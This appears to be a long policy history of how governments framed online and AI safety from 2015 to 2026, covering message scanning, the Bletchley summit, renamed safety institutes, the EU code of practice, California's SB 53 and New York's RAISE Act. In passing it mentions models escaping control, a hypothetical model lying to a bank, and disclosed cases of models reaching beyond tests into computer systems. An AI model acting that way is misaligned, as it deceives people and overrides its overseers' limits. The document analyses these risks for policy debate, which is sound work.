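In January 2026 the government announced that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has far fewer than 4.7 million children aged 8 to 15, so many must have had several accounts, and some accounts may have been inactive. News organizations had already found teenagers who fooled the age checks, some by frowning at the camera. The figure doesn't measure whether children sleep better, suffer less bullying or have moved to less supervised services. The regulator has commissioned a study that will follow young people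 for at least two years.

### Scanning private messages

Proposals to search private messages for images of child abuse are part of the disputes over both encryption and child protection. A company can compare the pictures its users send with a database of known images. End-to-end encryption prevents this, unless the user's phone examines each picture before encrypting it. Security researchers object that a government could later make the same software search for something else, such as banned political material.

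Police and child-protection charities have considerably influenced a proposed EU law on the subject. One of those charities, the American organization Thorn, also sells scanning software. When someone asked for Europol's e-mails with Thorn, Europol released some documents and withheld others, partly on grounds of public security, according to the European Ombudsman (2025), who investigated the refusal. Some of the material may well need protection, but citizens can hardly judge how much a supplier influenced a safety law if they can't see what it wrote to the police.

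Officials who say they are listening to victims still have to choose which victims to listen to, because victims don't all want the same thing. Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner who survived abuse as a child, has opposed the scanning of private messages because victims need to be able to talk in confidence.

The European Parliament has given privacy arguments more weight than the police group did. In June 2026, EU governments were trying to revive a temporary regime for message scanning, according to Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026). The Parliament was willing to let companies scan voluntarily but wanted to exclude encrypted messages, as Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal* reports. Its members were discussing the same crimes as the police, but they also answered to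 voters who don't want their messages read.

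## Artificial intelligence, 2015 to 2023: how safety became a subject of government

The warnings about advanced AI came mostly from people who built or studied it, whereas police officers and bereaved parents had brought the dangers of the internet to governments. At first the AI researchers and developers mainly warned one another, and in January 2015 they met privately in Puerto Rico. By November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on the subject. The agenda had narrowed by then. The researchers in Puerto Rico spent a whole session on jobs and the economy, but the work program that governments adopted in 2023 left jobs out.

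### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute organized the 2015 meeting. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and others had set up the nonprofit the year before to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names 79 people in the group photograph, including the three founders of DeepMind, Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and several economists and lawyers. Journalists could not attend, and nobody could repeat a speaker's remarks without permission. The program covered the economy, when machines might match human intelligence, what would happen if they then rapidly improved themselves, and law and ethics.

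Two years later the institute held a larger meeting at Asilomar, where biologists had drawn up rules for genetic engineering in 1975. The organizers condensed existing reports into a draft list of principles, surveyed the guests before they arrived, let small groups rewrite the list, and then polled everyone. They kept only the principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

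The final list in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has twenty-three principles, several of which concern distribution or culture, subjects the 1975 Asilomar meeting had kept off its agenda. The fifteenth is that the prosperity AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Others are that AI should be compatible with human dignity and cultural diversity, and that the people who control very advanced AI should respect the civic processes a healthy society depends on. The last would allow superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals".

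It is fairly easy to get 90 percent of a group to agree that prosperity should be shared if nobody has to say who will pay. The principles were not binding, and neither was the 2018 resolution in which California's legislature endorsed them.

The participants also had different reasons for signing. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, thought fewer people would be willing to misuse AI in a more equal world, so he considered sharing the benefits "very central to the safety question". Dan Weld, a computer scientist, was much more worried about job losses than about machines turning on people, and feared that talk of superhuman AI was a distraction.

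In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that a group of wealthy people and institutions with money in AI set the terms of a public debate, and that the principles avoid asking what kinds of future different people might want. They also argue that the meeting promoted *longtermism*, the belief that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now. They quote Paul Berg, who organized the 1975 meeting and later warned that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it is too late for this kind of self-regulation.

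Blue and Hogan get some facts wrong. They put attendance at over 1,000, but *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the institute's own record, lists about 157 people. They may have confused guests with signatories, who numbered in the thousands. They also name Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, among those conspicuously absent, though the record places her in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, another critic, spoke on a panel about law, and the head of the American Civil Liberties Union spoke on one about policy. The lower attendance figure helps their main argument, since a meeting of 157 invited guests is much more exclusive than one of 1,000. The presence of these critics weakens it a little, but the organizers still chose the guests, and the published program lists no speaker from a trade union.

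### Researchers who started with discrimination

Whittaker and Crawford founded the AI Now Institute in 2017 to study how AI was already affecting people. They belonged to a second research community, which focused on fairness and accountability. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been labeled higher risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

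A program's high-risk labels can be equally accurate for two groups of defendants and still wrongly label a larger share of the people in one group who won't reoffend. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, with 50 future reoffenders in the first and 20 in the second. The program labels 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high risk, and 60 percent of the labels in each group are right. It has wrongly labeled 20 of the 50 people in the first group who won't reoffend, or 40 percent, but only 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10 percent. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but as long as the program makes mistakes and the groups differ, somebody has to decide which kind of equality to give up. That is a distributive question, even though it arises in work that looks technical.

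The field got its own annual conference in 2018, with lawyers and social scientists as well as programmers. That year Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial programs for telling men from women in photographs misclassified up to about 35 percent of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Officials noticed this research. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights used a concept of safety broad enough to cover discrimination and bias. A government that wanted to make AI safe in 2023 could therefore draw on two research communities.

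### Two letters in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about a week later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. Besides the loss of human control, the letter raised concerns about propaganda, asked whether people should automate even fulfilling jobs, and objected to leaving such decisions to unelected technology executives.

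Gebru and three co-authors still disliked the letter calling for a pause. They argued, Blue and Hogan recount, that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" oversold the software and drew attention away from the companies responsible for it. They also objected to the idea of giving society time to "adapt" to AI, as if society had no say in what companies built. No leading company paused.

In May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the March letter, signed this statement, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field.

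The statement was a single sentence, which left less to disagree about, and it contained no demand that the companies stop doing anything. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may also have mattered. Governments already have officials for those risks, mostly scientists and security staff, so the comparison implied that similar officials should deal with AI. The statement did not mention the people whose jobs AI might take.

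### A taskforce in a hurry

Britain acted first, though the statement can't be the only reason, because the government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models in April 2023, a month before the statement appeared. At first the taskforce was meant largely to help the country build and adopt these models. By September its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had turned it toward testing them for danger, and "Frontier" had become part of its name.

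The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced seven members of its advisory board that month. Three were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency. Two were AI researchers, Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had both been at Asilomar in 2017. The others were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired a body representing the medical colleges, and Matt Clifford, an investor who was helping organize the coming summit. The board had no economist, trade unionist or social scientist.

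Hogarth's reasons were practical. A model that writes good software might help a hacker, and one that understands biology might help someone make a weapon. He thought somebody other than the companies had to check the models, or the companies would be "marking their own homework". When he arrived in June, the department that housed the taskforce had one researcher with experience of the most advanced models. He praised the taskforce's new director, Ollie Ilott, for "General Groves" energy, a reference to the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project.

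Specialists are a sensible choice for that job, since intelligence officers, for example, understand cyberattacks. But Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger argued in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* that narrow expertise produces poor results even when judged by safety alone. Engineers had designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and the resulting cars were more dangerous for women. One of the summit's aims was to keep AI aligned with "our values and intentions", and Vallor and Luger asked which technical experts were trained to decide whose values those should be.

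The taskforce did bring in some people from other fields. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined to work on social evaluations of AI. According to Computer Weekly, in October the taskforce also added Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team on ethics and accountability. In his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, published later that month, Hogarth counted eleven partner organizations across biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behavior by AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*.

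### Lazar and Nelson's argument

While Hogarth was still hiring, the journal *Science* published *AI safety on whose terms?*, a short article by Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office while it was preparing the 2022 Blueprint. They noted that big AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from their current products. Governments were turning to the same young research field for answers. Lazar and Nelson thought the field's technical agenda was inadequate, and that only a *sociotechnical* approach, which studies the software together with the people and institutions that use it, could limit present and future dangers.

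Part of this argument is about measuring danger accurately. Suppose a model gives good advice about welfare claims 98 percent of the time in laboratory tests. If a welfare office then fires most of its caseworkers and gives the rest two minutes per case, nobody will catch the bad advice it gives the other 2 percent of the time. A test of the model alone would miss this, much as British officials in 1986 misjudged the caesium in sheep because they knew too little about the hills and how the sheep grazed them.

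The other part, which is in the title, concerns who decides which harms count as safety and how much of each is tolerable. A researcher who can make a model more reliable has no special claim to make those decisions. The two parts need different remedies, since a government can satisfy the first by hiring sociologists and still leave the same people in charge.

The first part caught on quickly. In November 2023 Lazar helped bring safety and fairness researchers together for two days, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) notes that by January 2024 the British institute was itself calling for "sociotechnical infrastructure" to understand advanced AI. The official vocabulary had changed within six months of the article, but adopting a new word doesn't transfer any authority.

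### A hundred places at Bletchley Park

In June 2023, soon after the extinction statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a summit. It took place on November 1 and 2 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War.

In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, the organizers defined *frontier AI* as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In 2023 that mainly meant the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The standard rises as models improve, so a system can leave the category without changing at all. It also depends on what a model can do, and not on what anyone has done with it. A simple program that unfairly rejects a million job applicants is not frontier AI. (The organizers did leave room for a few specialized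 systems with dangerous abilities.)

Their definition of safety was much wider, covering physical, psychological and economic harm to anyone, whether deliberate or accidental. They then chose two kinds of danger for the summit: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems.

The organizers wrote that bias, misinformation and "mass automation" also mattered, but were best left to domestic policy and to international bodies already working on them, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. American nuclear law similarly separates safety from cost, but a state can refuse a reactor it thinks is too expensive. By contrast, the OECD can't stop a company from automating anything, and Britain's own plan at the time relied on existing regulators without giving them new legal powers.

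Clifford said the organizers were limiting the meeting to about 100 participants because the venue was small and they wanted a tightly focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Everyone else could follow online or attend one of 24 side events. The UK government's summary of the engagement, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), reports that people at these events raised discrimination, jobs in the creative industries and monopoly power, and that some wanted a larger role for social scientists. The British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* records one such discussion, about a few private companies dominating AI design. People could therefore discuss who would own AI, but at separate events held in a different building a few weeks before the summit.

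The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees names 120 organizations and governments besides the host:

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academic and civil-society bodies | 46 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Center for AI Safety, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Industry and related organizations | 40 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Palantir, Tencent |
| Governments | 27 | United States, China, Kenya |
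| Multilateral organizations | 7 | OECD, UNESCO |

UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 industry bodies attending had American headquarters. The categories are rough, since the research arm of the company Cohere counted as civil society. Attendees included critics from the fairness field, such as AI Now and Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, but no trade unions.

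### The unions' letter and the case for a narrow subject

On October 30 more than 100 organizations and individuals wrote to Sunak. Britain's Trades Union Congress helped coordinate the letter, whose signatories included the AFL-CIO and international union federations representing tens of millions of workers. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes it at length. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" that had marginalized the workers and communities AI affected most. They wanted it to deal with people losing their jobs "by algorithm", police surveillance, and a handful of big companies squeezing out small businesses and artists.

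The letter's signatories accepted the word "safety" but wanted it to cover more, writing that making AI "truly safe" meant tackling all of these problems. They also wanted seats. Two of them, AI Now and Mozilla, already had seats, which suggests that the complaint was about more than being left out, though for the unions that was a large part of it.

China's presence is probably the best argument for the organizers' choice. Some British politicians wanted to keep China out, but Sunak answered that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. The government later presented bringing those powers together as an achievement in its statement to the UK Parliament. China and the United States both have an obvious interest in keeping terrorists from making a virus, but their ministers would have had much more trouble signing a joint statement on police surveillance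 or workers' rights. The scientists of 1975 had also found it easier to agree once they set the other subjects aside.

But the agreement had limits. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, backed a plan to test new models before release.

### What the governments signed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) was broader than the summit's official scope. Its signatories wrote that fairness, bias, privacy and human rights needed attention and called these issues "critically important". They also welcomed inclusive economic growth and wanted to help developing countries catch up. But they agreed to work together on only two things, a shared scientific understanding of frontier safety risks and national policies to deal with them. The list includes no task on inequality, and the declaration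 does not mention unemployment, although "employment" appears in a list of places where people already use AI.

The summit's discussions went further than the text. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarizes eight roundtables. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on AI's effects on society and reported that known frontier systems posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Her group wanted governments to put ordinary citizens, including young people, on their advisory boards. Another group warned about concentrated power. Participants in the roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models did not present an existential risk, but that nobody could rule one out for future models.

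### Harris asks whose existence

Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, likewise extended the word "existential" to harms already occurring, in a speech at the embassy in London, not at Bletchley, on the summit's first day. She accepted that AI might make possible enormous cyberattacks and biological weapons that could endanger millions, as Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023) reported. But she said other threats were already doing harm and "to many people, also feel existential", as quoted in Becker's *Kamala Harris spotlights AI's potential harm in health insurance*. Her examples included an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. When an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit fake photographs, she asked, "is that not existential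 for her?"

In the usual sense of the word, it isn't. An existential risk threatens humanity as a whole, and a disaster that kills everyone is worse than one that ruins a life, however terrible that is for the person concerned. But Harris was talking about priority. Securitization theory describes leaders who claim urgency by calling something a threat to survival, and she claimed the same urgency for people whom the summit had assigned to other forums. She had some policy behind her, since two days earlier President Biden had signed an order that covered civil rights and workers as well as the most powerful models. (President Trump revoked it in January 2025.)

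All her examples were still injuries. She put more victims on the agenda, along with the civil-rights lawyers and patient advocates who know about such cases, but questions such as who should own the most powerful models are not about injuries.

In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), Brian Chen, policy director of the research group Data & Society, argued that people worried about AI's present harms should be wary of being welcomed into "AI safety". He drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account of the Truman administration, which promoted racial equality partly as a right to safety from "lawless violence". According to Murakawa, this made lawful violence look legitimate, and reformers ended up modernizing the police instead of limiting them. Chen feared that campaigners who accepted "AI safety" would similarly get audits and reporting requirements but lose the chance to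 challenge constant data collection or workers' lack of power.

Software audits are very different from American policing, and an audit can do real good if it gets a man his health plan back. But Chen was right that widening a safety frame is different from replacing it, as one Bletchley project shows. The summit commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, led by Bengio. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* notes that the first full edition came out in January 2025. The 2026 edition listed effects on jobs among the "systemic risks", according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. Mass automation, which the summit's organizers had left to other forums in 2023, had become part of the safety literature as a risk to assess.

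## AI institutes, laws and summits, 2024 to 2026

Scientists writing a report on AI can cover unemployment or discrimination whenever they think the evidence is good enough. Officials have less freedom because written rules must define what an agency may test for and which dangers a company must report. Governments wrote many such rules for advanced AI between 2024 and 2026. The laws dealt mostly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while the international summits, whose agreements are not binding, covered jobs, culture and economic development.

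### From Safety to Security in Britain

Britain's AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 with a fairly wide remit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. Its policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four things to test for: abilities that would help criminals or attackers, effects on society, weak safeguards, and abilities that might lead to loss of control. Effects on society included systemic discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy. The paper also suggested building platforms through which the public could have a say in how companies train models. In 2024 the government added grants for research on how society could adapt to AI, announced in *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research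 funding*.

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle insisted there that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If Hogarth was right, the institute never meant to do everything promised in the 2023 paper.

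Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that other programs in his department would deal with bias. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a government competition launched in 2023 with up to £400,000 in grants, far less than the £66 million a year that the AI Security Institute gets.

The institute's new partners included the Home Office, which is responsible for the police, and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Its interim director came from GCHQ, and other leaders had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. More than 100 technical staff work under them. The institute still studies how AI could change people's opinions and how society can withstand its effects, so the new name didn't end all research on social questions. Research on manipulation could stay because an enemy might use manipulation, whereas bias in a hiring program is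 usually not caused by an enemy.

Critics objected to the subjects the UK institute had dropped and to its new partners. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, was "deeply concerned" about the loss of focus on bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to the turn toward defense because military use of the same models carries its own dangers. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement to explore using AI in public services with Anthropic, a company whose models the institute tests.

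The renaming comes closer to a fair test of the effect of framing than a comparison between a city council and Congress. The country, the technology, the chair and presumably most of the staff stayed the same, but the institute's remit no longer included discrimination. However, Kyle changed the name and the remit together, so it's hard to say that one caused the other. He wanted economic growth and good relations with AI companies, and may have decided what the institute should stop doing before choosing a name to suit.

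### An American institute with three names

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in the Commerce Department, had a consortium of more than 200 organizations to advise it in 2024. Most were companies and universities, but the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, also belonged.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). He then told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute*,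 Carvao (2025) described this as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competitiveness. That seems right about the priorities, but although Lutnick dropped the word "safety", he kept the hazards that security officials know best.

The center was also to be industry's main point of contact in the government and to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, according to NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses it. Lutnick was giving one body the jobs of promoting an industry and judging its safety, which Congress had separated for nuclear power in 1974. Unlike the nuclear regulator, though, the center had no power to license anything.

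Security agencies and a few companies gained more authority over AI in 2026. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the center examine models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). In June, President Trump ordered a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The process involved the departments of Defense, Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*).

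The White House wrote a framework for vetting AI models before release and decided not to publish it. Only a select group of companies would know the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Smaller AI companies complained, as reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). In September, a coalition of organizations told the administration that Congress needed the framework to write laws, and that the public had to be able to oversee those doing the vetting (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

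There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Publishing the questions from a test of whether a model will help make nerve gas would show malicious chemists what to study, and companies could train their models to pass. But the rules on who tests a model, and what happens if it fails, don't help anyone make nerve gas. The British institute works on much the same hazards and publishes a good deal of its research, including an account in October 2026 of how one of its own tests went wrong. Security concerns therefore don't explain all of the American secrecy.

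By that autumn the American center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the president wanted federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its safety reports, and had $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Its officials had begun reporting informally to the White House, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. Critics feared political interference with the center's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money.

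The center has also relied on companies for some of its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of chemistry risks published by Scale AI, which sells data and testing services. Unions have no comparable role in deciding what to measure, though they would have little to say about a chemistry test.

### Four compulsory risks in Europe

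The European Union began with a much broader legal definition. Its AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry *systemic risk*. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that could spread widely and damage public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Discrimination can qualify, since equal treatment is a fundamental right in EU law.

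A company can show that it is meeting these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and took comments from more than 1,000 participants. The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every company had to study. In the third draft, from March 2025, the experts moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider, and rights organizations protested.

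The final code has four compulsory risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Discrimination went into a broader category of dangers that companies must consider but may decide not to analyze further. A company first lists the ways its model could damage any of the things named in the Act. Suggested topics include discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and concentrated power. The company then considers whether each danger is systemic, for example whether it comes from the model's most advanced abilities and could spread quickly. If so, the company must analyze it as thoroughly as the four compulsory dangers.

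So a specialist in discrimination at an AI company has to win an argument that a specialist in biological weapons can skip. The Commission's AI Office can disagree with the company's answer, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act. European officials therefore have legal grounds to press a company on rights, but can choose not to.

Other parts of the AI Act address discrimination more directly, with rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. Much of the responsibility for following these rules falls on the businesses that build or use a hiring program, not on the company that trained the underlying model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules, in some cases until December 2027.

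The code also has a chapter on copyright, which partly concerns a distributive question, whether artists and writers can keep companies from using their work to train models. Meta signed none of the chapters. Elon Musk's company xAI signed the safety and security chapter but not the copyright chapter, whose provisions it called an overreach. Because the chapters were separate, xAI could promise to look for cyberattack risks without committing to anything on copyright.

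Participation had formally been wide, but Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that model makers got their own workshops with the drafters. The model makers had information the drafters needed, but they also had the most to lose from a longer list.

### California's billion-dollar test

In September 2025 California passed SB 53, the first American state law written specifically for frontier AI. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which could exclude a very capable model that was trained efficiently. The largest developers must publish a plan for dealing with *catastrophic risk*, and what the plan has to cover depends on how the law defines that term.

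The definition in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) starts with the amount of harm. A model must be likely enough to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must arise from "a single incident", in which the model does one of the following:

1. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
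2. Without meaningful human supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It escapes the control of its developer or user.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes some exclusions, such as lawful activities of the federal government.

Suppose a state welfare department uses a frontier model to recalculate benefits, and a single mistake by the model takes $200 from each of 10 million people's accounts. The total loss is $2 billion. Would a developer have to plan for this kind of event?

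The amount is twice what the law requires. (Money already in someone's account is property. If the department had merely failed to pay the $200, lawyers could argue about that. An earlier version of New York's bill avoided the argument by referring to "rights in money or property".)

One faulty calculation on one night also looks like a single incident. Suppose instead that 40 counties had each run their own copy of the model and made the mistake in different months. The same people would have lost the same money, but the developer could have said that there were 40 incidents averaging $50 million each, none anywhere near the threshold.

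The example doesn't qualify because it has none of the required causes. Nobody made a weapon or attacked a computer, and the model didn't escape anyone's control, since it was doing the job the department gave it, though badly. Theft is the closest fit, but under California law theft requires intent to take someone else's property, and an arithmetical mistake involves no such intent. If an official properly reviewed the cuts before approving them, that would also rule out the theft clause.

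So this $2 billion loss falls outside the definition. If an unsupervised model lied to a bank and got it to transfer $1.1 billion, that could count as theft by false pretense and fall inside the definition, even though the loss is a little over half as large and the bank can probably bear it better. The definition gives money taken from a family on benefits the same weight as money taken from a bank, and in this case it excludes the family's loss entirely.

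The welfare example has a precedent. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme unlawfully demanded about A$1.8 billion from some 433,000 people, using a calculation much simpler than any AI model.

None of this would make the welfare department's mistake legal. Its victims could appeal or sue under other laws, and legislators may have thought that was enough. SB 53 determines which dangers the developer has to plan for and report to the state.

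SB 53 gives authority first to the developers, who write their own plans. According to the California Legislature's analysis, large developers must regularly send summaries of certain risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. The public can report critical safety incidents to that office, and the attorney general can sue developers. SB 53 takes authority from cities by pre-empting new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a city could not regulate that risk as Cambridge regulated genetic engineering in 1977.

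A separate part of SB 53 deals with ownership. It provides for a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give researchers access to machines they couldn't afford. Some of the group's seats go to labor organizations and consumer advocates. The legislature therefore invited unions to discuss who gets to use the computers, but this part of the law doesn't affect what counts as a catastrophe.

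New York followed with the RAISE Act, whose final version Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Officials there probably know more than most about people losing money from their accounts. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states use the same definition of catastrophic risk, so the welfare example doesn't meet it in New York either. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* adds that the state attorney general can also enforce some of the duties.

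### Four summits and a changing name

While these definitions were getting narrower, the summits that began at Bletchley Park were taking on more subjects.

| Summit | Participants | Declared subjects |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 100 participants; 28 countries and the EU signed the declaration | Misuse and loss of control |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the main declaration; a larger group of ministers signed a second text | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
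| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries; about 60 countries signed | AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration; a public exhibition drew huge crowds | "People, Planet and Progress", with seven working groups, one of them on safe and trusted AI |

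Work and culture were official topics at the Paris summit. Fifteen months earlier, the organizers of Britain's Bletchley summit had left mass automation to other bodies, and unions had written a letter from outside the meeting. In Paris, Christy Hoffman, head of the international union federation UNI Global, warned the summit that AI would increase inequality if workers had no part in introducing it.

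Companies' promises changed as well. In Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to state the point at which a model's risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that point. In New Delhi, leading companies promised to test their models in more languages and to share anonymous data on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs. An engineer who studies biological weapons would be useful for the first set of promises, but for the second a government needs labor economists and speakers of languages such as Telugu.

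This is about what one would expect if the frame shapes the agenda, but it's a very rough test. India would probably have wanted to discuss economic development under any title, and France wanted investment. Size also affects who is invited, since an organizer with 1,000 places can include unions without turning anyone away. Seoul is the best comparison, because Britain was again a host and only six months had passed since Bletchley. The hosts dropped "safety" from the title and added two subjects to the agenda, though one of them was innovation, which companies were happy to discuss.

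Neither the United States nor Britain signed the declaration in Paris. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain complained that the declaration didn't do enough about national security, and renamed its institute three days after the summit ended. The wider agenda alone can't explain why they didn't sign, because both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, and that was broad too.

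None of the four declarations was binding, so people who wanted to discuss work gained a place at meetings that could only make recommendations, while the laws on frontier models still dealt mainly with attacks and loss of control.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checking:

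1. Internal controls watch for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats while a company trains and runs its models. They should also stop models from getting into other people's computer systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems.

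The worry about models breaking into computer systems was well founded, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond a test. But the accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes three simple terms in the accord: press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

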